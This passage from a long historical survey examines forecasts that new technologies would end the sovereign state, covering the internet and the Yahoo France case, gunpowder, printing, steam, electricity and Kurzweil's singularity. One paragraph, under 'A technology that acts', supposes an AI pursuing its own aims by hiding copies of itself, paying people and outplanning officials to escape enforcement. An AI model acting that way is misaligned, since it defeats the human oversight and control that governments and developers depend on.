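The lawyers David Johnson and David Post made a more rigorous case in "Law and Borders", a few months after Barlow. They gave four reasons for law to follow borders. A government has physical power over the people inside its territory. Most of an act's effects fall near where it is committed. A law gets its legitimacy from the consent of the people who live under it. And a border warns travellers that the rules are about to change. They argued that all four reasons fail online, because a website is equally visible everywhere, its effects fall wherever people read it, its readers have elected no common government, and they cross no frontier to reach it. If every country applied its own law to every site, each publisher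 would have to obey all of those laws. Johnson and Post proposed that courts treat cyberspace as a separate place, where network operators and users would make the rules.

James Dale Davidson, an investor, and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times*, applied the argument to public finance in *The Sovereign Individual* (1997). They thought that the size of governments depends on how much can be gained through violence. Factories and mines cannot be moved, so an industrial state could threaten their owners and tax them heavily. Microprocessors would let the most productive people work anywhere, and encryption would let them keep their money as digital cash that no official could find or seize. States would then have to compete for rich residents as hotels compete for guests. They could no longer afford pensions and welfare, and the nation state would break up.

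Elkins made a milder forecast in *The Second Magellanic Age*. He expected organisations without territory to take over some of the state's functions, but he also predicted that nation states would grow in number and have to share influence with them. This forecast has proved more accurate than any of the bolder ones, although it is also harder to refute.

### Yahoo in a Paris court

French law forbids the display of Nazi objects for sale. In April 2000 two French anti-racist groups sued Yahoo, whose American auction site listed such objects and was open to users in France. Yahoo's defence was much like Johnson and Post's argument. The company said it could not tell where its visitors were, so obeying a French order would mean applying French law to the whole world.

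The judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, asked three experts whether this was true. One of them was Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols. The experts reported that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users from their network addresses, and nearly 90% if it also asked visitors their nationality. Yahoo was already showing French visitors advertisements in French. In November 2000 Gomez gave the company three months to block French users from the Nazi auctions or be fined 100,000 francs a day. Yahoo had a subsidiary in France, so it had assets that a French court could reach. In January 2001 it banned Nazi items from its auctions everywhere, though it denied that the court had forced it to.

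Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, both law professors, built much of *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) around this case. They pointed out that governments rarely need to catch a foreign publisher, because they can put pressure on a local intermediary with offices and staff within reach, such as an internet provider, search engine, bank or card company. In 2002, for example, New York's attorney general persuaded Citibank to block card payments to online casinos, most of which were abroad. Determined gamblers could find a way round this, and determined collectors could still buy Nazi medals. Goldsmith and Wu argued that law works without perfect obedience, as long as it makes the forbidden thing difficult or expensive enough that most people do not bother.

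Britain had used this method before the internet. In 1964 Radio Caroline began to broadcast pop music to Britain from a ship outside British waters. Parliament responded in 1967 with an act that punished people in Britain who supplied such ships or advertised on them. The case illustrates Holsti's point in *The Paradoxes of Territoriality as an International Institution* that claims that territory is losing its importance need a benchmark from earlier periods. Barlow compared the internet with a state that controlled everything inside its borders, but no such state had existed.

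Goldsmith and Wu saw harm as well as benefit in the return of state power. Governments could also silence dissidents with the kind of pressure on intermediaries that had kept Nazi auctions out of France. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information that helped them identify Shi Tao, a journalist who had emailed a censorship order to a website abroad. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

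### Taxes, platforms and crime

Capital became more mobile, as Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected, but average tax revenue in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, did not fall as a share of national output. It was about 33% in 2000 and 34% in 2023. Digital cash arrived with Bitcoin in 2009, and many people used it to hide money, but most of them bought and sold it through intermediaries called exchanges. In 2017 an American court ordered Coinbase, a large exchange, to give the tax authorities records on roughly 14,000 accounts. Governments had also begun to make banks report foreigners' accounts to their home countries. The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, estimates that offshore tax evasion by the wealthy fell by about two thirds within ten years, though it finds that multinational companies still shift large profits to tax havens.

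Johnson and Post were right that private operators would write many of the rules of online life. Platforms decide what billions of people may post, and they settle more disputes between buyers and sellers than any court could. The two lawyers imagined many small communities whose members could leave if they disliked the rules. Instead, a few large companies write most of the rules, and their size and wealth make them obvious targets for governments. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, regulators can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

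Barlow's claim about enforcement holds up best for crime. In 2021 a gang of hackers shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the eastern United States, and the company paid a ransom of about 75 bitcoin. Investigators recovered about 64. Many such gangs work from Russia, which does not extradite its citizens. Their safety therefore depends on a sovereign state that declines to act against them, and they would be less safe in a world without borders.

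### What the forecasters left out

In both cases the forecasters reasoned from what a technology made possible and assumed that the state would not adapt. They concluded that the state had lost its function because missiles could reach any city, and later that it had lost its jurisdiction because data could cross any border. But governments responded to the bomb by replacing defence at the frontier with the threat of retaliation, and to the internet by putting pressure on local firms instead of pursuing foreign publishers. *The State’s Ability to Ensure Its Own Survival* describes flexibility as one of the dominant characteristics of territorial rule and says that states have very often been able to adjust.

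The criticism fits the internet writers better than the atomic scientists. Einstein and his colleagues thought hard about how states would respond, and hoped they would form a world government. They overlooked deterrence, a less demanding response that left sovereignty in place. Herz did analyse deterrence, but judged it too unstable to rely on.

Two failed forecasts are also a small sample. By Laplace's rule of succession, no successes in two cases would still leave a 1 in 4 chance that the next technology ends the sovereign state. The cases are more useful for showing how states survived, because one can then ask whether the same means would work against AI.

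### A technology that acts

States dealt with the bomb by controlling uranium and the plants that enriched it, and with the internet by threatening companies that had bank accounts. Advanced AI currently gives them both physical things to control and companies to threaten, since it runs on scarce chips in large data centres that belong to well-known firms. In this respect AI is easier to govern than Barlow's cyberspace, and anyone who forecasts that it will escape the state because software has no location would be repeating his mistake. The forecast would be stronger if capable models could run on cheap, widely available machines, because states would then have too many owners to watch.

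The larger difference is that an AI system could plan, which warheads and web pages cannot do. Yahoo obeyed because its managers feared fines. An AI system that pursued its own aims might not fear them, and it could hide copies of itself, pay people to act for it or adapt as officials closed in. The usual comparison with the Manhattan Project, to which the economic historian Adam Tooze objects, does not cover this possibility. States have long faced opponents who plan and adapt to enforcement, such as smugglers, tax lawyers and hostile governments, and have mostly survived them. But those opponents are people of roughly the same ability as the officials they face, so that experience is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which by definition could out-plan the officials trying to contain it.

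AI might also change who carries out the state's adaptation. In every case so far, human judges, tax inspectors and soldiers did this work, and the state continued to need them. If governments adapt to AI by handing that work to AI systems, they may enforce their laws better than ever and so avoid the fate that Barlow and Herz predicted. But the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear would begin with just this kind of success. States' past adaptation is therefore evidence against the forecast that AI will make them too weak to govern, but not against the fear that they will stop needing people as they adapt.

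## 1955–2025: Historians on gunpowder, printing, steam and electricity

Guns may have helped to create the sovereign state. Many historians believe they made war so expensive that European rulers had to build tax offices, treasuries and permanent armies to wage it. Others have credited the printing press with breaking the Catholic Church's hold on western Europe, and steam and electricity with remaking work. These are better precedents for the AI forecasts than the atomic bomb and the internet, which did not end the sovereign state, because in these cases the institutions did change. Historians disagree about how much of the change the technology caused.

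### The stirrup and feudalism

A dispute about medieval cavalry shows how a claim of this kind can fail. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White traced feudalism to the stirrup. Historians then used "feudalism" for a social order in which lords granted land to warriors in return for military service. White argued that stirrups braced a rider, letting him strike much harder with a lance. In his account, Charles Martel, who ruled the Franks in what are now France and Germany, saw the advantage in the 730s and began to replace infantry with cavalry. Warhorses were expensive, so Martel gave his horsemen land to support them, and his successors spread this arrangement over much of Europe.

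Hemming's *The Great Stirrup Controversy* describes what became of this argument. In 1963 Peter Sawyer accused White of "technical determinism" in an article shared with Rodney Hilton, who dealt with White's claims about the plough. In 1970 Bernard Bachrach and Donald Bullough re-examined the medieval sources and discredited most of White's evidence. Judging by surviving pictures, western horsemen did not use stirrups until at least a century after the supposed switch to cavalry. The Anglo-Saxons knew of stirrups by 1066 but still fought the Normans on foot. Peter Connolly, an expert on the Roman army, later reconstructed a four-horned Roman saddle from archaeological finds, and the historian Ann Hyland tried one on her own horse. They showed that a rider could thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups.

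Sloan points out in a commentary on the book that White also had to explain why stirrups would have had this effect among the Franks in particular. Byzantine cavalry had stirrups by about 600, but the emperor went on paying his soldiers out of taxes. White himself wrote in the same book that a new device opens a door without forcing anyone through it. Hemming still found a version of the simpler story in a textbook published in 2021, so forecasters who rely on general histories can easily pick up a causal claim that specialists gave up decades ago.

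### Gunpowder and the tax state

The Spectator (1962) remarked in its review of White's book that historians no longer saw the gun as "the weapon that shot feudalism in the back". Michael Roberts had already proposed a longer chain of causes in a lecture in Belfast in January 1955, arguing that Europe went through a "military revolution" between 1560 and 1660. Black explains in *Was there a Military Revolution in Early Modern Europe?* that it began with new tactics and drill in the Dutch and Swedish armies. Musketeers who fired in volleys needed constant practice, which gave rulers a reason to keep them through the winter instead of dismissing them. Commanders with such troops planned more ambitious campaigns and wanted larger armies, which required more taxes and officials.

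Parker, in *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660*, objected that Spain already had permanent armies with elaborate support services. His book *The Military Revolution* (1988) placed more emphasis on fortresses. Cannon could bring down a high medieval wall, so Italian engineers designed low, thick walls with angled bastions, from which defenders could fire on anyone who came close. An attacker then had to surround the town and dig trenches, often for months, and needed far more infantry than before. The Spanish crown had about 20,000 soldiers in the 1470s and, on paper, 300,000 in the 1630s.

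The sociologist Charles Tilly explained how armies of this size changed government. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he argued that rulers built states largely as a by-product of paying for war. A king who wanted an army had to find out what his subjects owned, tax it and borrow against future taxes, which required assessors, treasuries and courts. Subjects who could resist made him bargain, and some won a say over taxation. Rulers who could not raise enough money tended to lose territory to those who could. Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

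In Tilly's account, guns raised the cost of war, but local conditions determined what kind of state emerged. Dutch cities could borrow from their own merchants and managed with a small bureaucracy. Russian tsars had few merchants to borrow from, so they relied on landlords who forced the countryside to supply men and grain. Poland's nobles could buy the same weapons as their neighbours but would not pay for a large army, and between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the country among themselves. Even complete knowledge of cannon in 1500 would not have been enough to predict whether a given country would end up with a parliament, an autocrat or no state of its own.

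Stronger states may also have come before larger armies. In *A Military Revolution?* (1991), Jeremy Black argued that much of the growth in armies came after 1660, once rulers had reached settlements with their nobles, and that these settlements made the growth possible. The two accounts are compatible, since taxes pay for soldiers, who help to collect taxes. But if both are true, historians cannot treat the gun as the single starting point.

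The boldest version of the thesis holds that the military revolution also let Europeans conquer other continents. Sharman (2019), in *Empires of the Weak*, replies that Europeans had no general military superiority in the early modern era. His earlier article, *Myths of military revolution*, points out that European expeditions overseas lacked the features that defined the revolution in Europe. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and trading companies did much of the fighting in Asia. According to StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, Sharman also notes that the Ottomans, Mughals, Safavids and Chinese built large empires in the same period, and that disease did more than weapons to defeat the peoples of the Americas.

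The *New York Journal of Books* review of *Empires of the Weak* contrasts Sharman with the economic historian Philip Hoffman, who thinks constant war among European rulers improved their gunpowder weapons faster than anyone else's. Europeans ruled 84% of the globe by 1914, but they acquired much of it in the nineteenth century, when they also had steamships and factory-made rifles. Sharman's evidence comes mostly from overseas, so it does little to weaken Tilly's argument about taxes inside Europe, but it does more to weaken the assumption that whoever has the more advanced military system wins.

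### Printing and the Reformation

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable metal type in Mainz by about 1450, and Martin Luther began his protest against the Church in 1517. The Reformation that followed overturned institutions. Protestant rulers closed monasteries, took church land and put themselves in charge of the clergy. In their survey of the research, Becker, Pfaff and Rubin (2016) treat the Reformation as an important example of institutional change and consider the role of new media in starting it.

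Elizabeth Eisenstein made the classic case for the importance of the printing press in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Scribes introduced new errors every time they copied a book, whereas a printer could produce hundreds of matching copies and correct the mistakes in the next edition. Scholars in distant cities could therefore consult the same page and build on it. Print also preserved ideas, because authorities found it much harder to destroy a thousand pamphlets than a few manuscripts.

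Adrian Johns disputed the first part of this in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). Early printers pirated one another's work and corrected pages in the middle of a print run, so copies of Shakespeare's First Folio of 1623 differ. Readers had good reason to distrust print, and in Johns's view they came to rely on it only after guilds, licensers and learned societies had spent generations policing it. Eisenstein and Johns debated in the *American Historical Review* in 2002, mainly over whether the press had effects of its own or only those its users gave it. Evidence from East Asia partly supports Johns. Chinese printers used woodblocks centuries before Gutenberg, and Koreans had metal type by 1377, but no comparable religious break followed in either country. The comparison is imperfect because a script with thousands of characters made movable type less useful.

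Economists had found no sign of the printing press's effects in figures for whole economies, so Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, compared European cities that had presses before 1500 with otherwise similar cities that had none. Between 1500 and 1600, the cities with presses grew 60% faster. If a city without a press grew by 30% over the century, a comparable one with a press would have grown by about 48%.

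Printers might have chosen cities that were about to prosper, so Dittmar checked whether the printing cities had an advantage before they got their presses, and found none. He also used distance from Mainz as what economists call an instrument. At first, few people outside Mainz knew how to cast type, and those who had learned the craft carried it outwards, so nearby cities tended to get presses earlier. If distance from Mainz affected a city's growth only through printing, any growth that distance predicts must come from the press.

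Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, used the same instrument to estimate that a city with a press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. His earlier drafts put the effect at 57.4 points for cities in the Holy Roman Empire within ten miles of a press, with weaker results for western Europe as a whole (Rubin 2011), and at 52.1 points (Rubin 2012). The three figures do not contradict one another, because they measure slightly different things and the published one is a minimum, but they suggest that the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

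Both studies depend on the assumption that distance from Mainz mattered only because of printing. For religion this is debatable. Mainz lay in the most politically divided part of Europe, where a preacher who angered one ruler could find protection from another, and that may have helped the Reformation whether or not anyone printed Luther's sermons. Local rulers certainly affected its spread, since printers could bring Luther's arguments to a town but could not close its monasteries. *Adopting a New Religion* (2011) uses the dates on which German territories introduced Protestantism to show how rulers shaped its spread. According to the paper, nobody knew for much of the sixteenth century whether the emperor would tolerate the new faith, so a lord ran less risk in adopting it if a strong neighbour had already done so.

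### Steam's small and late contribution

Economists class steam, electricity and computing as general-purpose technologies, meaning that they have many uses, have much room for improvement and make other inventions more valuable. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) used growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker. He multiplied the growth in steam power per worker by the share of national income that went to engine owners, then added the savings from cheaper power.

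Between 1850 and 1870, steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year, and income from steam engines made up 1.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives about 0.06 percentage points of growth a year. Cheaper power added another 0.06 points. Crafts did a similar calculation for railways.

| Period | Steam engines | Railways | Total, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
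| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

At its peak, steam raised output per worker by about 8% over twenty years. During the decades most people associate with the industrial revolution, its contribution was close to zero. James Watt patented his engine in 1769, and Crafts put the lag before its main effect at about 80 years in an earlier version of his paper and about 100 in the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004).

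High cost was the main cause of the delay. In a Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower of steam power cost £20.40 a year in 1800 and the same in 1830, when water wheels still supplied as much power as steam engines. Engineers then learned to build boilers that could safely hold high pressure, and by the mid-nineteenth century high-pressure engines burned two-fifths as much coal as Watt's engines for the same work. The yearly cost fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

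Growth accounting can miss benefits that reach other firms. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg, in *A General Purpose Technology at Work*, studied the Corliss engine, an efficient American steam engine that let manufacturers move from riverside sites to cities. Crafts accepts that such effects may have been important after 1850. Including them would raise the estimate of steam's contribution after that date, but not before it.

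British factories show that institutions can change quickly even when productivity grows slowly, contrary to what a sceptic might infer. Richard Arkwright opened a water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, where hands worked fixed hours for wages. Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, decades before steam's contribution to growth peaked. Factory labour and its regulation therefore began without much help from steam, which later spread them across the country.

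### Electricity and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Firms had spent heavily on computers, yet output per hour in American business grew by only about 1.4% a year between 1974 and 1990. Economists call this the Solow paradox.

David (1990) answered Solow's remark about computers with a historical comparison in "The Dynamo and the Computer". Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. By 1899, electric light had reached only 3% of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. David wrote that an observer in 1900 could have said of dynamos what Solow said of computers.

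Factory owners were slow to adopt electricity because they had to rebuild their factories to get the full benefit. In a steam-powered mill, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The first owners to electrify often kept the shafts and used an electric motor to turn each section, a system known as group drive. The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could then remove the shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work, but few wanted to scrap a mill that still ran well.

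The benefits of electricity arrived in the 1920s. David and Wright (2003) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that American manufacturing output, relative to the capital and labour used, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by over 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

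Electricity was only part of that cause. Political changes freed power companies from regulation by town governments, so investors could finance large regional networks, and the real price of power fell. The war and then new immigration laws ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought in over a million people a year. Real hourly wages in industry rose to 50–70% above their level a decade earlier, and employers had a strong reason to use labour better. David and Wright think the surge came from the combination of these changes and electrification. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites other estimates that electricity accounted for between a quarter and a half of the decade's productivity growth.

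Damron's own study is the best factory-level test. He collected state reports on 714 cotton mills in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, when the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Better-run mills may have electrified first, so he compared each mill with itself before and after the change, and with mills that did not change in the same years. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10%. Mills that switched entirely to electricity were more productive than those that kept some steam or water power, as David's account predicts.

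The best-paid men in the electrified mills earned about 4.5% more and the best-paid women about 3.5% more, while the lowest wages did not change. In other industries, wages' share of output was about 4% lower in electrified factories than in those without electricity, but this gap was no longer statistically significant when Damron followed the same factories over time. Electricity thus changed who gained from factory work, but workers still lived on wages.

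Damron also found that factories were more likely to electrify if they were within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant or belonged to a corporation, which could raise capital more easily. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) relies on the slow spread of electricity.

Computers have only partly followed the same path. American productivity growth rose to about 2.4% a year between 1996 and 2001, and David and Wright saw signs of a further surge, but growth slowed again from about 2005. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2023) sets out possible explanations for the weak figures, including that firms have yet to retrain staff and reorganise, that innovation itself has become less productive, and that the measurements are faulty.

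Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, suggested that there was never much of a paradox. Computing and telecommunications added about 0.7 percentage points a year to American growth between 1974 and 1990, nearly twice what steam and railways added to British growth at their peak. He thought people had expected too much because they overestimated the impact of earlier technologies.

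### Institutions that permit or block technology

Power companies and immigration laws affected how electricity spread, and some scholars think the influence of institutions on technology is more important than the reverse. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Nations Fail* (2012) that rulers often block inventions that would make their countries richer, because new industries create rivals for power. They had argued in a 2006 article that rulers are most likely to do this when their position is neither secure nor openly contested. Secure rulers have little to fear from change, and rulers with strong competitors risk losing power if they fall behind.

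Russia under Nicholas I is one of their examples. His finance minister, Egor Kankrin, opposed railways partly because he thought easy travel would make people restless. In 1850 Russia had about 500 km of track and Britain nearly 10,000 km. After Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, its government began to build railways in earnest, and in 1861 it freed the serfs. A threat from abroad had made the old policy too dangerous, much as one would expect from Tilly's argument.

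When British textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines that threatened their livelihoods, Parliament made the offence punishable by death in 1812 and the government sent in thousands of troops. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, sees this willingness to override people harmed by new technology as one reason why Britain industrialised first. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016) he argues that Europe's political divisions also mattered, because a thinker persecuted in one country could move to another and keep his readers, so no government could suppress an idea everywhere.

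Scholars can also overstate the power of a decree to block a technology, as White overstated the effects of the stirrup. Acemoglu and Robinson say that an Ottoman sultan banned Muslims from printing in Arabic script in 1485, and that this is why the first official Ottoman press opened only in the 1720s. In "Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?" (2017), the historian Kathryn Schwartz found that the evidence for the ban comes mainly from later European writers. Ottoman readers may have been content with books copied by scribes.

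American farms are a clearer case, because the technology was already in use nearby. In 1930 factories got most of their power from electricity, but only about 10% of farms had it. Private companies saw little profit in running lines to scattered houses. From the mid-1930s the federal government lent money to farmers' cooperatives that built their own lines, and within about twenty years most farms had electricity.

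### How long the changes took

Historians study these cases because they are reputed to be transformative, so they are not a fair reference class. But the table below shows how long the better-supported changes took. Each lag starts at the technology's first practical use in the region concerned, except the stirrup's, which is White's own claim.

| Technology | Institutional change claimed | Lag | Strength of the causal evidence |
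|---|---|---|---|
| Stirrup | Feudal grants of land | A few years | Very weak: western riders adopted stirrups too late, and cavalry could fight without them |
| Gunpowder | Tax-funded states with permanent armies | 200–350 years | Moderate: rulers did raise taxes for war, but stronger states also made larger armies possible |
| Gunpowder | European empires overseas | 200 years or more | Weak before the late eighteenth century: the expeditions were small and lacked the new military system |
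| Printing | The Protestant Reformation | 70–150 years | Moderate: comparisons of cities agree on the direction but not the size, and rulers made the final choice |
| Steam | Factory work for wages | 80–100 years to its peak effect on growth | Weak for the origin of factories, which began with water power; better for their spread to cities |
| Electricity | Reorganised factories and a high-wage labour market in the United States | About 40 years | Strong for productivity; weaker for wages, because mass immigration ended at the same time |

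## 1958–2024: The singularity and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Gunpowder, printing and electricity took decades or centuries to change institutions. From the 1950s on, a few mathematicians and computer scientists predicted a much faster change, after which nobody could say what human life would be like. Writers now call this the singularity, after the mathematical term for a point where a function stops behaving normally, such as by becoming infinite. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil later dated it to 2045, using trends he traced back to the origin of life.

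### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on the atomic bomb and early computers. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, published in 1958, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology". It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. This is an argument from a trend, and Ulam recorded no cause or date for the singularity.

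Ulam also said that von Neumann's detailed knowledge of history shaped his view of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation", the technique of extending a function beyond the region where it is known. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were right, but the further calamity he expected almost immediately afterwards did not come.

In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), von Neumann argued that industry had grown safely since the eighteenth century because it could keep spreading over more territory, and that the world was running out of room. He argued that new technologies had effects too large for existing countries to contain. Herz made a similar argument about the bomb two years later, but sovereign states have so far survived.

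*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) makes an argument that does not rely on any trend. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

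Good's mechanism does not imply any particular speed for the explosion, or even that it would continue. If the first redesign added 50% of the machine's original ability, the next 25%, the next 12.5%, and so on, its ability would never more than double. The philosopher David Chalmers later set out the premises more carefully. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but the date was a guess that did not follow from the mechanism.

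Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this range largely on the steady trend of improvement in computer hardware. His account of what would happen next relied on a mechanism instead, drawing on Good's argument and an analogy with evolution. People can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, and he expected superhuman machines to be as far ahead of people. He thought von Neumann had been talking only about ordinary technical progress.

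Even a perfect hardware forecast would have left the date very uncertain, because nobody knew how much computing power a brain has. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others thought they might be ten billion times too weak. If power doubles every two years, computers would match the brain by about 2012 on the first estimate and in about 2058 on the second.

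Vinge also wrote that if his forecast failed, hardware would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of such complicated chips, and no machine would ever "wake up". Processor clock speeds did stall around 2004, but mainly because faster chips overheated, and engineers kept fitting more transistors on each chip. The period in which he expected the singularity ends in 2030.

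He said less about institutions, but he repeated a remark by the engineer Eric Drexler that governments with sufficiently advanced technology might decide they no longer needed citizens. Kulveit and colleagues developed that worry into a full argument more than thirty years later.

People now use "singularity" more loosely. Altman said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reports that experts disagree with him because AI cannot yet learn as it runs or make itself smarter. Altman's claim is true in Vinge's sense only if a system more intelligent than people already exists.

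### Moore's law as the fifth paradigm

The hardware trend began as an observation about manufacturing. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year. He predicted 65,000 components by 1975, and that year he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Chipmakers kept up the pace only by spending more and more. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

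Kurzweil thought Moore's law was one part of a much longer pattern. In a 2002 talk, *The future of accelerating intelligence*, he described plotting 49 computing devices from the previous century. The devices used electromechanical parts, then relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The amount of computing a dollar could buy grew exponentially through all five technologies, which he called paradigms. Moore's law described only the fifth, and he expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth.

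Kurzweil gave the general theory in his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Each paradigm follows an S-curve that flattens as engineers reach the method's physical limits. By then a great deal of money depends on further progress, so people look for a replacement, which starts its own S-curve with a higher ceiling. The S-curves form one exponential when joined end to end.

The joined curve's long-run growth depends on how far each new method raises the ceiling and how long it takes to reach it. Suppose that each method's ceiling is 100 times higher than the last and that each takes 20 years to reach it. Performance then grows by about 26% a year. If the next ceiling is only ten times higher, or the replacement takes 40 years, growth slows. In Alexander's example, aircraft engineers also replaced one type of engine with another, but the speed record eventually stopped rising.

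Kurzweil's reason for expecting replacements on time is positive feedback. He explained in *What's Your Law?* (2004) that each stage of evolution uses the methods produced by the stage before, so it moves faster. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. If people add to the stock of knowledge, W, in proportion to what they already have, it grows exponentially. Kurzweil added that the resources devoted to the work also grow exponentially, at some rate r. With c as a constant, this gives

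dW/dt = c × e^(rt) × W

In Kurzweil's law, the percentage growth rate itself rises over time, which he called exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth. This is faster than any ordinary exponential but remains finite at every date, so the law has no true mathematical singularity, unlike von Foerster's population equation.

He therefore had to choose 2045 by another method. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he estimated that $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s. If the world spent $1 trillion a year at that price, it would add 10³⁵ calculations a second each year. He put all human brains together at 10²⁶, so each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of humanity. Kurzweil chose this billionfold threshold. At the 2005 talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2005), he said information technology doubles every 12 to 15 months. At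 that rate, a threshold a thousand times lower would bring the date forward by 10 to 12 years.

Kurzweil's best-known claim, that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, depends on a similar choice. The rate has to double every decade, the same period Henry Adams used for coal power. Counting each decade at its final rate gives a total of 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. But a "year of progress" has no unit of measurement, so no measurement could show whether the forecast had come true.

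### How the countdown chart works

To extend the law beyond computers, Kurzweil drew a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". He listed turning points from the first life to the personal computer and plotted the number of years between each one and the next against how many years ago it happened. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, which suggests that major changes have followed one another faster and faster for billions of years.

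A short list of the same kind, with rough dates counted back from 2005, shows why the line is so straight.

| Milestone | Years before 2005 | Years to next milestone | Gap as share of time to 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First life | 3.8 billion | 3.26 billion | 86% |
| Cambrian explosion of animal life | 540 million | 480 million | 89% |
| First primates | 60 million | 57 million | 96% |
| Stone tools | 2.6 million | 2.3 million | 88% |
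| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 289,000 | 96% |
| Farming | 11,000 | 10,445 | 95% |
| Printing in Europe | 555 | 426 | 77% |
| Telephone | 129 | 101 | 78% |
| Personal computer | 28 | – | – |

If a milestone happened T years ago and the next one happened T′ years ago, the gap between them is T − T′. The gap can never be longer than T, because the next milestone has also already happened. In logarithms,

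log(gap) = log T + log(1 − T′/T)

The first term gives a straight line, and the second moves points only slightly off it. As long as the gap is at least a tenth of T, the point lies within a factor of ten of the line, on a chart where T ranges over more than eight factors of ten. Almost any list that has fewer entries further back in time will therefore look straight.

People's lists of milestones do thin out further back in time. People remember the telephone and the computer as separate revolutions a century apart, but nobody divides the Cambrian period into centuries. Fossils cannot be dated that precisely, and few readers would care about such fine divisions.

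The chart would also have pointed to a singularity in other centuries. A scholar in 1500 could have listed farming, writing, Christianity, universities and printing. With modern dates, the gap between each milestone and the next is 55% to 88% of the time from the earlier milestone to 1500, so the line would have run straight towards 1500. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made a similar objection in his 2006 essay "The Singularity Is Always Near".

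Kurzweil anticipated the charge that he had picked milestones to fit his theory. He drew a second chart from 15 lists, including ones based on the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan's work, and got much the same line. This answers the charge well, but it does not remove the bias the lists share, because their compilers all lived at about the same time and knew recent history in more detail.

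Kurzweil's better defence is data that do not depend on anyone's memory, such as the prices of computing and DNA sequencing. These trends are real and steep, but they cover about a century at most. If the countdown chart fails, he therefore loses most of the evidence that his law applies to all of evolution.

### Modis and the S-curve alternative

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, had collected much of the data in Kurzweil's second chart but drew the opposite conclusion from it. In a 2002 paper he assumed that all milestones were equally important, so a shorter gap after a milestone meant that it had brought faster change. He fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the resulting values and preferred the S-curve. On that curve, change was fastest around the end of the twentieth century, so life should become steadily less hectic from then on.

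Modis used the same kind of milestones, so memory distorted his curve as well. He also concluded from his S-curve that the universe is roughly halfway through its life, because a logistic curve takes as long to flatten as it took to rise. Few astronomers would accept this estimate, because it depends on when people invented the computer.

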